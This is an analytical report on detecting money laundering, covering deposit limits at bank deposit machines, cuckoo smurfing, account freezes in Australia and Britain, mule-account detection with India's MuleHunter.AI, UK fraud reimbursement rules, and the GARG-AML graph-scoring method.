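In July 2016 the bank rated the remaining risk from its machines as low, partly because staff were filing suspicious matter reports about them. The bank introduced its first daily deposit limit in November 2017, three months after AUSTRAC sued. The limit was A$20,000 and applied only to deposits into personal accounts with the bank's own cards, so a launderer could get round it by using several cards or another bank's card. In April 2018 the bank replaced it with a limit of A$10,000 a day on each account, whatever card the depositor used, with exceptions for some businesses that handle a lot of cash.

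The second limit would have restricted the syndicate most on its busiest days. On 29 and 30 June 2015, the syndicate deposited about A$898,000, which it sent abroad from fourteen accounts. Under the limit, those accounts could have received at most A$280,000 through the machines over those two days. The limit would have been less of an obstacle to a more patient launderer, since sixteen accounts each receiving A$10,000 a day could have taken in the A$14.3 million of early 2015 in ninety days, half the time the syndicate took. The bank and AUSTRAC agreed that earlier limits would have disrupted the laundering, which seems right for a syndicate depositing money this quickly.

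Limits on machine deposits may also push depositors towards bank staff. AUSTRAC's *Detect and Report Cuckoo Smurfing* (2021) describes a person in Perth who laundered an estimated A$430,000 in small deposits, some at machines and some at branch counters. AUSTRAC thought machine limits had probably led the person to use the counters, where a teller can see who is depositing the cash.

### Cuckoo smurfing

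The depositor in Perth put the cash into other people's accounts, not accounts held in false names. Many of the owners were probably expecting money from abroad and had no idea that it would come from criminals. This is called cuckoo smurfing, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Unlike a recruited money mule, the account holder has not agreed to pass anything on.

Suppose a father in Jakarta wants to send A$36,000 to his daughter, a student in Sydney. He pays the equivalent in rupiah to a remitter, a business that transfers money abroad. The remitter is corrupt. It keeps the rupiah for now and gives the daughter's account details and the amount to a laundering syndicate with drug cash in Sydney. The syndicate's smurfs put A$36,000 of that cash into her account in four deposits of A$9,000. The remitter then hands the father's rupiah to the syndicate in Indonesia.

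The father's legitimate money goes to the remitter and then to the syndicate in Indonesia, while the syndicate's criminal cash goes to the daughter in Australia. No money crosses a border, as in the Chinese networks' mirror transactions, but here the father thinks he has bought an ordinary transfer, and his daughter receives what he promised her.

If her bank investigates her, it finds a real student with a genuine passport and a family that supports her. If asked about the money, she says her father sent it, which she believes, and the total is right. Checks on the customer therefore tend to reassure the bank, and the A$36,000 may be too small to stand out.

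The case of Arslan Shaffi and Salman Khan shows roughly how much the choice of key matters. Police in New South Wales alleged that the two men laundered about A$1.78 million through 101 Commonwealth Bank accounts between October 2014 and May 2015. The averages below come from the figures in AUSTRAC's claim.

| What someone adds up | Deposits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit | 1 | about A$7,000 |
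| One account | 2 or 3 | about A$17,700 |
| Both depositors | 255 | A$1,784,408 |

Two or three deposits over seven months would not make an account look suspicious, but a depositor would struggle to explain 255 deposits into 101 accounts. Police could add up the deposits because the men had kept their paperwork. Officers found receipts for more than A$3 million in the men's home and used the deposit slips to compile a list of accounts for the bank. Courts sentenced Shaffi to five years in prison and Khan to three.

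A bank that doesn't have the depositor's receipts needs other ways to recognise the same person across deposits. AUSTRAC advises keeping camera footage and looking for one card or mobile number used to pay into several accounts, reused names, and cash deposited far from where the account holder lives. If a customer says the money came from abroad but no international transfer instruction matches the cash, an unregistered remitter may be involved.

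Some recipients knew what was happening and ignored it, according to AUSTRAC, and others chose a corrupt remitter to evade tax or currency controls at home. Some accounts also stood out. One on the police's list belonged to an unregistered charity and received 319 deposits at branch counters in seven months, worth A$2.87 million in total, with as many as 30 in a day. The bank's automated rules raised no alert for structuring. An internal intelligence bulletin described the payments as typical of a charity. It also recommended referring the customer to the team for high-risk cases, but nobody made the referral.

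### Predicting the next deposit in Perth

When a smurf pays into accounts at several banks, no single bank sees all the deposits. AUSTRAC set up the Fintel Alliance in 2017 to bring banks, police and other agencies together, and Commonwealth Bank was a founding member. Analysts from the member organisations share intelligence at AUSTRAC's offices in Sydney and Melbourne.

Australia's best-documented case against cuckoo smurfing involved a syndicate that tried to move A$5.4 million in six weeks. According to AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance*, the smurfs made 1,879 deposits into 167 accounts, including 87 deposits at machines in Perth in one day. The average account received about eleven deposits totalling A$32,000. FST Media's *AUSTRAC issues guidance on growing money laundering threat* reported that the accounts were spread across Australia's major banks and that ANZ, one of the largest, led the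 work on the case.

The analysts worked out where the smurfs were likely to go next, so that police could be nearby. Place and time were more useful for this than account details, because the account holders were often innocent and the syndicate could choose new ones every day. Police arrested five people and seized cash, drugs and firearms. The same intelligence later led to more arrests and the seizure of another A$4 million.

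This is one success, chosen by AUSTRAC, which runs the partnership. AUSTRAC doesn't say how often the forecasts sent police to the wrong place, or how many innocent people officers stopped. The deposits were also unusually frequent, and a syndicate making only five deposits a day would be much harder to predict.

AUSTRAC announced in April 2025 that it was expanding the Alliance to analyse data closer to real time. During the 2024–25 financial year, it also made the Alliance's Collaborative Analytics Hub permanent. Partners pool and analyse data on this platform. AUSTRAC's description of the work, updated in March 2026, does not include the number of laundering cases the hub has found. Meanwhile, the Alliance has turned its attention to "micro-laundering", in which criminals break large sums into many small payments, often through illegal gambling sites.

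### Who loses when the account is frozen

Police can also freeze the recipient's account, but in cuckoo smurfing a freeze after the deposit takes nothing from the criminals, because the remitter pays the syndicate in Indonesia once the cash reaches the daughter's account. The family has paid A$36,000 but cannot use the A$36,000 it received.

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered this problem in *Lordianto v Commissioner of the Australian Federal Police* (2019). Sanko Lordianto and Indriana Koernia, a married couple from Indonesia with permanent residency in Australia, had moved A$4.5 million there through money changers. Smurfs deposited A$2.8 million of it across five states in 390 deposits of less than A$10,000 each, including at least 35 on one day. In 2016 police obtained an order freezing just under A$6 million in the couple's accounts.

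Under Australian law, money linked to a crime loses that status if someone else acquires it for "sufficient consideration", meaning a fair commercial price, without knowing about the crime and in circumstances that would not arouse a reasonable suspicion. The account holder must prove all this on the balance of probabilities. The law aims to make crime less profitable, and this exception is how it protects innocent people.

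The judges ruled unanimously against the couple. Koernia had used the money changers because they offered a better rate than banks. On their instructions, she had split her rupiah into smaller sums and paid them into strangers' accounts, once making five payments in little over half an hour. She got no written receipts for the transfers. It is hard to call those circumstances free of suspicion, even if she knew nothing about drug money.

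A ruling in a second appeal, heard at the same time, is more worrying for families. By a majority, the judges rejected one appellant's claim because the appellant was a "volunteer", someone who had given nothing in return for the money, according to the High Court of Australia's summary, *Lordianto & Anor v Commissioner of the Australian Federal Police* (2019). A student living on gifts from her parents may be in the same position, however careful she has been. AUSTRAC advises customers to use only legitimate banks and remitters and to tell their bank about suspicious deposits, but this helps only if they can tell which remitters are legitimate.

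The United Kingdom has had a similar dispute. In 2019 its National Economic Crime Centre moved to freeze 95 accounts containing about £3.6 million, mostly held by overseas students who might not have known anything was wrong, according to Radio Free Asia's *Crime Agency Freezes Bank Accounts of Chinese Students Studying in U.K* (2019). Barristers at Doughty Street Chambers objected that the students had become targets because their families sent money by hawala, an informal transfer system that many people use innocently. The National Crime Agency, which carried out the operation, said criminals had used money declared as support for a student to buy goods for export to China. If so, some of the accounts were used for more than receiving an allowance, although that doesn't show that the students knew.

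The authorities' main answer was that they would have to prove a link to crime before the state could keep the money in a frozen account. But the law firm Kingsley Napley notes that a freeze can last up to two years, and that in practice the account holder has to offer an innocent explanation. Investigators often apply for a freeze without telling the account holder and need to meet only a low standard of suspicion, according to Foundry Chambers' *Benjamin Waidhofer successfully sets aside account freezing orders obtained ex parte*.

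Courts do sometimes release frozen money. In 2024 a judge in Leicester ordered that about £1.3 million from three frozen accounts be paid to an overseas company that said it was the rightful owner and a victim of fraud (3 Raymond Buildings, *Release of £1.3 million secured from frozen account under new POCA provision*, 2024). That company can afford lawyers more easily than a student with £38,000, the average in the 95 accounts.

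Freezing could still hurt launderers indirectly, by scaring customers away from cheap informal remitters. Yan's *Warnings issued after Britain freezes Chinese students' bank accounts* reports that after the British freezes, China's embassy in London reminded its citizens to exchange money through legal channels. If enough families follow that advice, corrupt remitters will have fewer transfers to use for laundering. But deterring customers this way harms the families whose accounts are frozen first.

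## Money mule accounts and India's MuleHunter.AI

Unlike the student in Sydney, who keeps the money that smurfs pay into her account, a money mule passes it on. Fraudsters need mules to move stolen money out of reach before the victim complains and somebody freezes it. Few ordinary customers receive a large sum from strangers and send nearly all of it away within the hour, so this pattern can help the mule's bank spot the account. The innovation hub of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, built MuleHunter.AI to recognise mule accounts by their behaviour.

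### How people become mules

Recruiters find many mules on social media. They offer a job, a business opportunity or an overpayment for something the person is selling online, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. Someone who sells a bicycle for £200, receives £900 and sends back the difference has moved £700 for a criminal, but may think the buyer just made a mistake.

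Other recruits know more. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) describes some who take a cut, many who answered a job advertisement or a message promising commission, and a few who never learn what their account was for. Criminals also coerce people, according to the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub's web page *MuleHunter.ai*. The Home Office's *Lived experiences of money muling* cites a British government action plan that covers mules and financial exploitation together.

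Some fraudsters buy ready-made accounts instead of recruiting mules. In July 2026 police in Delhi broke up a syndicate that they say supplied company accounts to fraudsters for three or four years and handled more than ₹70 crore (₹700 million). They seized 248 complete account kits, 38 SIM cards and 28 fake company stamps, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026). They arrested six people, including a bank branch manager. Police also accuse officials and associates linked to a second bank of helping to open accounts without proper identity checks. The buyer of such a kit can run the account himself, as David did with his nominee accounts at TD.

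Mules outnumber the people who recruit them. In 2023 a Europol operation across 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. Police arrested 1,013 people, so even if all of them were mules, more than nine in ten of the mules identified were not arrested.

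Many mules are young. Cifas, which runs Britain's National Fraud Database, recorded over 22,000 mule cases in 2025 under a new category. It recorded more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier, and 57% of them involved people under 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). A 69% rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, which leaves more than 14,000 for the second half if both totals count the same thing. Cases may therefore have fallen slightly since late 2025, and some of the earlier jump probably came from banks getting used to the new category.

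*Following the Fraud*, a study by the London security think tank RUSI, found that the money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes. More than half of it leaves within an hour, according to RUSI figures in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*.

The British evidence on AI is about false identities. Cifas recorded more than 242,000 cases of identity fraud in 2025 and says generative AI tools fuelled them, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. More than 63,000 of the cases involved bank accounts. Criminals could use accounts opened this way as mule accounts or to borrow money in somebody else's name. The figures don't separate the two uses, and they don't show how many mule accounts criminals opened with AI or whether AI agents run any of them.

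### What the mule's bank can see

A student in India might receive ₹10,000 a month from her parents. One week, twelve people pay a total of ₹200,000 into her account, and she transfers out ₹195,000 the same day. Her bank can see that 97.5% of the money left within a day, that she had never dealt with any of the twelve people before, and that she received more than eighty times her usual weekly amount. The activity would look more suspicious if she had opened the account only a month ago.

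But she may have organised a holiday for twelve friends and paid the travel agent, and the amounts and timing would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, the bank needs to know who the other people are. It would help to know whether the receiving account also takes money from suspected mules, or whether somebody uses the student's phone to operate several customers' accounts.

A fixed rule, such as an alert when a customer pays more than a certain number of new people within a few days, flags the holiday organiser if it is strict and misses careful mules if it is loose. OCBC, a Singapore bank, replaced its rules with a model that combines about 280 measurements of each customer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model compares the customer's last seven days with the last 180, measures how much money passes straight through, and counts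 the customer's links to people whom banks have already reported as suspicious. The model is made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A language model then turns the main reasons for each alert into a short explanation for the analyst.

In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If analysts reviewed every alert, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. But the 89% doesn't measure how many mules the bank missed. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100, so the bank sends them only the most suspicious.

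Ahmad and Deodhar make more use of the links between accounts. They worked with five years of Indian banking records that the RBI's hub had released, including 94,063 usable accounts, of which 2.6% belonged to confirmed mules. Their model treats every account, transaction, address and postal code as a point in a network. Two accounts registered at the same address are then two steps apart, and two that pay the same person are four steps apart. The model scores each account on its own history and on what surrounds it within three steps. (GARG-AML, by contrast, scores accounts by the shape of their payment network.)

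On accounts held back for testing, the model found nine in ten mules, and 83% of its alerts were correct. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of the innocent accounts. Of the roughly 370 mules, it found 115 more than the best decision-tree model did. But two of the tree models did better on the first hundred alerts, so a bank that can investigate only a hundred cases might do just as well with the simpler method.

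The test also used fairly generous cutoff dates. The model could use a mule's history up to the day before investigators reached their conclusion, by which time most of the money had probably gone. For innocent accounts, the history stopped a day before the last transaction. The researchers had to choose some date, but a model can learn to exploit the difference between the two cutoffs instead of learning what mules do. They acknowledge that their way of encoding time could introduce such a pattern.

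### MuleHunter.AI

MuleHunter.AI grew out of consultations between the RBI's Reserve Bank Innovation Hub and Indian banks. According to the hub, online financial fraud made up 67.8% of cybercrime complaints in the second quarter of 2022, and the fixed rules banks used to find mules were slow and often wrong. The hub developed the tool after studying 19 kinds of mule behaviour and tested it at two large state-owned banks, according to *RBI Launches AI-Powered Model, MuleHunter.AI, to Combat Mule Bank Accounts*, from the exam-preparation site Vajiram and Ravi. Rajesh George (2026) reported in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi that the tool checks for money from many sources, rapid transfers and fake identity papers, and tracks devices and internet addresses.

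Five banks were using MuleHunter.AI by August 2025, including Canara Bank and Punjab National Bank. A finance ministry answer in Parliament, reproduced by TaxGuru, later put the number at 26. Adoption is still incomplete, and in April 2026 the government's top financial services official urged banks to adopt the tool, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026).

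The published results give little detail. An RBI official said in August 2025 that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach* (2025), but the report doesn't explain how accuracy was measured. In November, the RBI's governor said the tool had a good success rate and was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025). That figure counts the accounts the tool flagged, and the article doesn't report how many of their holders turned out to be innocent.

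The news site MediaNama asked the RBI how many accounts banks had identified or acted on with the tool. The RBI refused to answer, saying that it held the information in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests, according to the blog Mahitiadhikar (2025). That may justify withholding figures on individual banks, but it is harder to see how a national error rate would hurt any of them, especially since the governor had already given a national monthly total.

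Indian authorities had identified about 2.74 million mule accounts by July 2026, according to *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026). At 20,000 a month, MuleHunter.AI would have needed more than eleven years to find that many, so most were probably identified in other ways, such as through victims' complaints.

The tool looks for suspicious accounts inside one bank, so the hub has also set up a registry of suspected mules that banks can share. A bank that identifies a mule adds the account to the registry, and other banks can check it when somebody applies to open an account. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reported that six banks had joined by June 2026. A second stage will give each digital payment a risk score based on both the payer and the recipient, so that a bank can let the payment through, delay it or ask questions.

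The registry makes it harder to use the same mule at one bank after another. It does nothing about a new recruit, whose name isn't on it. It can also spread a mistake, because a customer whom one bank has wrongly listed may then face extra checks at the others. (Projects Aurora and Hertha tested what analysts gain from seeing payments across banks, which is a different matter from sharing a list of names.)

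### Why most alerts can be wrong

A hypothetical bank has one million accounts, 0.3% of which belong to mules. Its detector catches 90% of the mules and flags 1% of innocent customers.

| | Mules | Innocent customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 9,970 | 12,670 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 987,030 | 987,330 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 21% of the flagged customers are mules. The detector is right about 99% of innocent customers, but there are so many of them that the remaining 1% outnumber the mules by more than three to one. If p is the share of accounts that belong to mules, r the share of mules that the detector catches and f the share of innocent customers that it flags, then

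share of alerts that are correct = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

For half of its alerts to be correct, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate, f, from 1% to about 0.27%, close to the share of mules among its customers.

The formula also shows how much a published result depends on the share of mules in the data. At the 0.3% rate in this example, the share of correct alerts from the model that Ahmad and Deodhar tested would fall from 83% to about 35%, even if its error rates stayed the same. Mules may be rarer still. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection*, which describes a project with one of India's largest private lenders, puts true cases at less than 0.0035% of the data. If that refers to accounts, a million accounts would include fewer than 35 mules, and the detector in the table would flag about 10,000 innocent people while catching about 30 mules.

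Accuracy, in the usual technical sense, is the share of all accounts that a detector classifies correctly. By that measure, the detector in the table scores 99.0%, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 99.7%. On the Indian data, where mules are more common, that program would still score 97.4%. The 95% reported for Canara Bank is therefore unimpressive if it means accuracy in this sense, but excellent if it means that 95% of flagged customers were mules. If it means that the tool caught 95% of known mules, most flagged customers could still be innocent.

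A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If an analyst as reliable as the detector, but whose mistakes were unrelated to it, reviewed all 12,670 flagged customers, about 2,430 mules and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. About 96% of those still flagged would be mules, but the review would miss another 270 mules. In practice, the analyst looks at many of the same records as the detector and will be fooled by some of the same holidays. At OCBC's pace of about 100 cases a week, reviewing the whole list once would also take nearly two and a half years.

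The money may be gone in 15 minutes, so a bank that waits for an analyst to review a flagged account will often be too late to save it. But if the bank immediately freezes every flagged account, most of the money it freezes will belong to innocent people.

### Frozen accounts in India

India's authorities have been under pressure over both mule accounts and account freezes. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee rejected the government's reply on cyber fraud as largely procedural and said it failed to stop stolen money from leaving through mule accounts, according to webindia123's *Parliamentary panel rejects govt response on cyber fraud* (2026). The same month, the Supreme Court considered the situation of people whose accounts had been frozen.

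The court was hearing a case on victims of "digital arrest", a fraud in which callers pose as officials and frighten people into paying. On 4 August it gave the RBI four weeks to produce a standard procedure for mule accounts, according to The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026). The court also told states and police to get a government complaints system running quickly, and asked for figures on complaints by state and by bank. The judges said people with frozen accounts should ordinarily try that system first, but that using it doesn't stop them from going to court.

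Draft rules published by the RBI in September would require a bank to put an immediate hold on any suspected mule transaction of ₹1,000 or more and tell the customer why. The customer would have 20 days to explain, and the bank ten more days to decide. If the explanation satisfied the bank, it would have to lift the hold at once. Otherwise it would report the transaction to the police and lift the hold after another 30 days, unless an authority ordered it to keep the hold. Without such an order, no hold could last more than 60 days, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). The RBI took comments until 2 October and proposed that the rules start in April 2027.

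The draft defines a suspected transaction as one flagged by the bank's monitoring systems, including AI tools. Read literally, this means the hold comes before human review. In the example above, 9,970 innocent customers could lose access to some of their money because of an alert. A customer who gave an explanation on the first day might still wait ten days for an answer.

The draft limits the damage by reserving holds on entire accounts for exceptional cases. If a shopkeeper with ₹80,000 in the bank unknowingly sells a phone to a fraudster for ₹5,000, the bank holds only the ₹5,000 and she can still pay her rent. That seems the right compromise when banks have to act within minutes and are often wrong. It works less well against mules, since a bank can hold a payment only while the money is still in the account.

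### Making the mule's bank pay

A bank has little financial reason to look hard for mules among its own customers. When a fraud victim sends £10,000 to a mule, the victim's bank gets the complaint, and either that bank or the victim bears the loss. The mule's bank has only processed two payments, one in and one out. Looking for mules takes staff time, and the bank sometimes loses an innocent customer it wrongly suspected.

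The Indian draft would penalize a bank that established an account was a mule's and filed no suspicious transaction report, but not a bank that never looked closely enough to find out.

Britain has gone further by requiring payment firms, since October 2024, to repay most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money themselves. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim, according to Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that the earlier scheme was voluntary and that the shared liability was new. The mule's bank in the example would now owe £5,000 even if it had suspected nothing.

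Targeting receiving firms made sense. In the first half of 2024, smaller firms received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups, measured by value, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Payments Industry Intelligence reports that a fifth of the money Lloyds Bank tracked had gone through a single digital finance firm. Fraudsters, like the launderers who chose TD, seem to have found the firms with the weakest checks.

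Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, a summary of the independent evaluation, estimates that the rule cut losses by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms reported stronger controls on incoming and outgoing payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000 and that the firms with the worst records improved most. The evaluation estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after firms' higher costs.

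These are estimates of what would have happened without the rule, which is hard to know. Losses in the first half of 2024, before it took effect, were already 18% lower than a year earlier, so a simple comparison of before and after would give the rule too much credit. But the greater improvement at the worst firms is what one would expect if the liability mattered, since they had the most to lose. (It is also what one would see if unusually bad firms had simply drifted back towards the average.)

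Victims have clearly benefited. In the first 18 months, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases under the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The evaluation found no significant sign that people took less care because they expected their money back, which had been one worry, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless.

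The rule does give receiving firms a reason to hold innocent people's money. If £10,000 arrives in an account flagged by the detector in the table, there is a 21% chance that the holder is a mule. If every mule's payment led to a claim, letting the money through would cost the firm about £1,070 on average. Holding it wrongly might lead to no more than a complaint for the firm, while the customer misses a house deposit. Deadlines like those in the Indian draft could protect the customer, as could compensation for wrongful holds.

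Under the British rule, liability also stops at the firm that receives the victim's payment. If the mule sends the £10,000 to a second mule at another bank, the second bank owes nothing. The rule also applies only when a victim has been tricked into paying, so a bank would owe nothing for drug cash handled by a customer like David.

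## Scoring accounts by the shape of their payment network: GARG-AML

OCBC's model for finding mules relies mostly on how each customer behaves. A launderer can make each mule's behaviour look ordinary by recruiting more mules and sending each of them less. But the money still has to reach the launderer, so the mules must eventually pay it into one or a few accounts, and their payments together form a recognisable shape. GARG-AML (Graph-Aided Risk Grading for Anti-Money Laundering) scores every account on how closely the payments around it match that shape. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

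A payment network is a map of who pays whom, with accounts as points and payments as arrows from payer to recipient. Two shapes are typical of smurfing, scatter-gather and gather-scatter. In scatter-gather, one account sends money to several others, which pass it on to a single account. In gather-scatter, several accounts pay one in the middle, which then pays several others. Gather-scatter is common in cryptocurrency, where "mixing" services pool coins from many owners and pay them out again. According to Deprez and colleagues, banks' rules often total the payments from account A to account B separately from those from A to account C, so they can miss a sum that A divides between B and C.

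### How the score works

Suppose A pays B, C and D, who all pay E. To score A, the method puts A, its direct counterparties (B, C and D) and their counterparties (E) in a matrix, in the order A, E, B, C, D. An entry of 1 means that money has passed between two accounts, in either direction.

| | A | E | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
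| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix has four blocks. In a pure smurfing pattern, the top-right block is full because every mule deals with both A and E. The bottom-left block mirrors it. The top-left and bottom-right blocks are empty because the mules do not pay one another, and neither do A and E. The method calculates each block's density, which is the share of its cells that contain a 1, leaving out cells whose value is known in advance, such as those linking A to its own counterparties. It then subtracts the density of the blocks that should be empty from the density of the one that should be full.

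Deprez and colleagues weight the two empty blocks by size, so the formula comes down to counting links. If A has n direct counterparties and there are q accounts one step further out, then

score = (links between the two groups) / (n × q) − (links inside either group) / (n(n − 1)/2 + q(q − 1)/2).

For A, n is 3 and q is 1. All three possible links between the groups exist and none of the three possible links within them do, so A scores 3/3 − 0/3 = 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. B, C and D also score 1, so the method flags the mules as well as the accounts at either end. An ordinary account in the paper's small example network scores −0.06, because its counterparties also deal with one another.

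This version ignores which way the money went. A second, directed version divides the accounts into senders, intermediaries and receivers, which gives nine blocks. Two of them should be full (senders to intermediaries, and intermediaries to receivers) and the other seven empty, so money flowing backwards lowers the score. The directed version works badly for mules. From B's position, A and E are both direct counterparties, C and D count as senders, and there are no accounts left to count as receivers. B's score drops to 0 or 0.18, depending on how the blocks are averaged. Mules make up most of the accounts in a smurfing pattern, and the directed score did worse than the simpler one in most of the tests.

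### One bank's part of the pattern

GARG-AML assumes access to the whole payment network. A bank has records only of the payments its own customers make or receive, so the score it calculates for an account depends on which other accounts the bank also holds.

| Accounts at the bank | Payments on record, of six | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 1 |
| A and E | 6 | 1 |
| B, C and D | 6 | 1 |
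| A, B and C | 5 | 2/3 |
| A and B | 4 | 1/3 |
| A only | 3 | No second step to score |

A bank that holds only the accounts of A and B can see A's three payments and B's payment to E. It sees one of the three possible links between the groups, which gives 1/3. A bank that holds only A's account can see that A paid three people, but not what they did next.

Which accounts a bank holds matters more than how many. Every payment in the pattern goes from A to a mule or from a mule to E, so a bank that holds both A's and E's accounts has a record of all six payments, and so does a bank that holds all three mules' accounts. If A, E and each mule use different banks, no bank's records show the pattern. A's bank has a record of three payments out, E's bank has three payments in, and each mule's bank has one payment in and one out.

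Deprez and colleagues also tested the score with partial records, using simulated data with thousands of banks. On average, the largest bank had records of 7% of the accounts and payments within two steps of its customers, and the fifty largest together had 42%. Removing records did not reliably make the score less accurate, but for the largest bank's customers, the score ranked launderers no better than chance even with the full network. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much seeing more of the network helps, which Projects Aurora and Hertha measured more directly.

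### Smurfs added to artificial networks

The researchers first tested the method on 66 artificial networks that began with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 accounts. They added smurfing patterns with two to ten mules each. Some patterns were separate from the rest of the network, some connected two existing accounts through new mule accounts, and some used existing accounts as senders, mules and receivers.

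The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen account from a smurfing pattern ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one; random ranking would score 0.5. The decision tree learned from labelled examples, using each account's undirected score along with its neighbours' scores and numbers of counterparties. FlowScope, an earlier method, searches for large flows through intermediaries.

| How the pattern was added | Undirected score alone | Decision tree using the score | FlowScope |
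|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from the network | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| New mules | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Existing accounts as mules | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The bottom row is the most worrying because it most resembles a student who answers a job advertisement and lets a stranger use her account. Her rent and shopping payments are also in the network, and they obscure the pattern so much that the score alone does worse than random guessing. Even with the tree, only about a third of the alerts for such patterns were correct. Police in Delhi say a syndicate sold company accounts to fraudsters. Those accounts are more like the new mules, which are easier to find.

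On average across all the patterns, 94% of the tree's alerts were correct. This overstates how well the method works, because in the smallest networks between 40% and 74% of all accounts belonged to a smurfing pattern.

### The IBM datasets

A harder test uses data from a simulated economy. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual world of people, companies and banks, in which people draw salaries, companies buy supplies, and criminals earn money from crimes such as extortion and smuggling. The criminals launder their income partly through eight set patterns, including scatter-gather and gather-scatter, and partly through ordinary spending such as paying employees. The simulator tracks criminal money from one payment to the next. If A pays B $100 from a crime, B pays C $50 of it and C pays D $25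 of that, the simulator labels all three payments as laundering.

Deprez and colleagues used two of the six datasets IBM released from this world. The smaller has 515,080 accounts and 5.1 million transactions, of which about 0.1% are laundering. The larger has 2,054,390 accounts and 176 million transactions, of which about 0.06% are laundering. The two smurfing shapes account for about 26% of the laundering transactions in the smaller dataset and 8% in the larger, so even a perfect smurfing detector would miss most of the laundering.

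The labels apply to transactions, but GARG-AML scores accounts, so the researchers had to decide what share of an account's transactions must be labelled as laundering for it to count as a launderer's. With a cut-off of 10%, the smaller dataset has roughly 2,300 such accounts, about 185 of them for scatter-gather. The table shows how many of these accounts each method ranked in its top thousand.

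| Method | Any laundering | Scatter-gather |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected score alone | 16 | 1 |
| Decision tree using the score | 163 | 122 |
| GraphSAGE, numbers of counterparties only | 40 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE, with amounts and other details | 717 | 153 |

GraphSAGE is a graph neural network. It combines a description of each account with descriptions of its neighbours and their neighbours, and learns from labelled examples which combinations point to laundering. It therefore covers the same two steps as GARG-AML. When GraphSAGE had only the numbers of counterparties, the tree put more launderers in the top thousand. Once GraphSAGE also had amounts, currencies and the number of banks each account dealt with, all of which GARG-AML ignores, it did far better than the tree on laundering in general.

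GARG-AML was designed to detect scatter-gather, and with a tree it came fairly close to the neural network, GraphSAGE, on that pattern. On the larger dataset it fell far behind, finding 5 scatter-gather accounts in its top thousand compared with GraphSAGE's 190.

The undirected score did best when an account counted as a launderer's only if more than 90% of its transactions were laundering. Very few accounts met that definition. In the larger dataset, the score ranked such an account above an innocent one 91% of the time, about as often as the simpler GraphSAGE did. With two million accounts, that still leaves an average of about 179,000 innocent accounts ranked above each launderer's.

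### What the method throws away to save time

Each account's score depends only on accounts within two steps, so a bank can calculate many scores at once. But the accounts within two steps of a supermarket's or electricity company's customer can include much of the network. Deprez and colleagues therefore first divide the network into communities of accounts that deal mainly with one another and delete every link between communities.

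In the smaller IBM dataset, dividing the network deleted 23% of all links and 33% of the laundering links. Of the two target patterns, scatter-gather lost 4% of its links and gather-scatter lost 57% before scoring began. Deleting the hundred busiest accounts instead removed only 7% of all links and none from either pattern, but it removed about a third of the laundering links that fit no set pattern. Dividing the network worked better when even a little laundering made an account count as a launderer's, while the fuller network worked better when only accounts used almost entirely for laundering counted.

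FlowScope was faster than GARG-AML. AutoAudit, which reorders the whole matrix to make smurfing patterns stand out, could not finish processing some networks of 10,000 accounts within 16 hours and ran out of memory on those of 100,000. The neural network was also fast but needed a specialised graphics processor.

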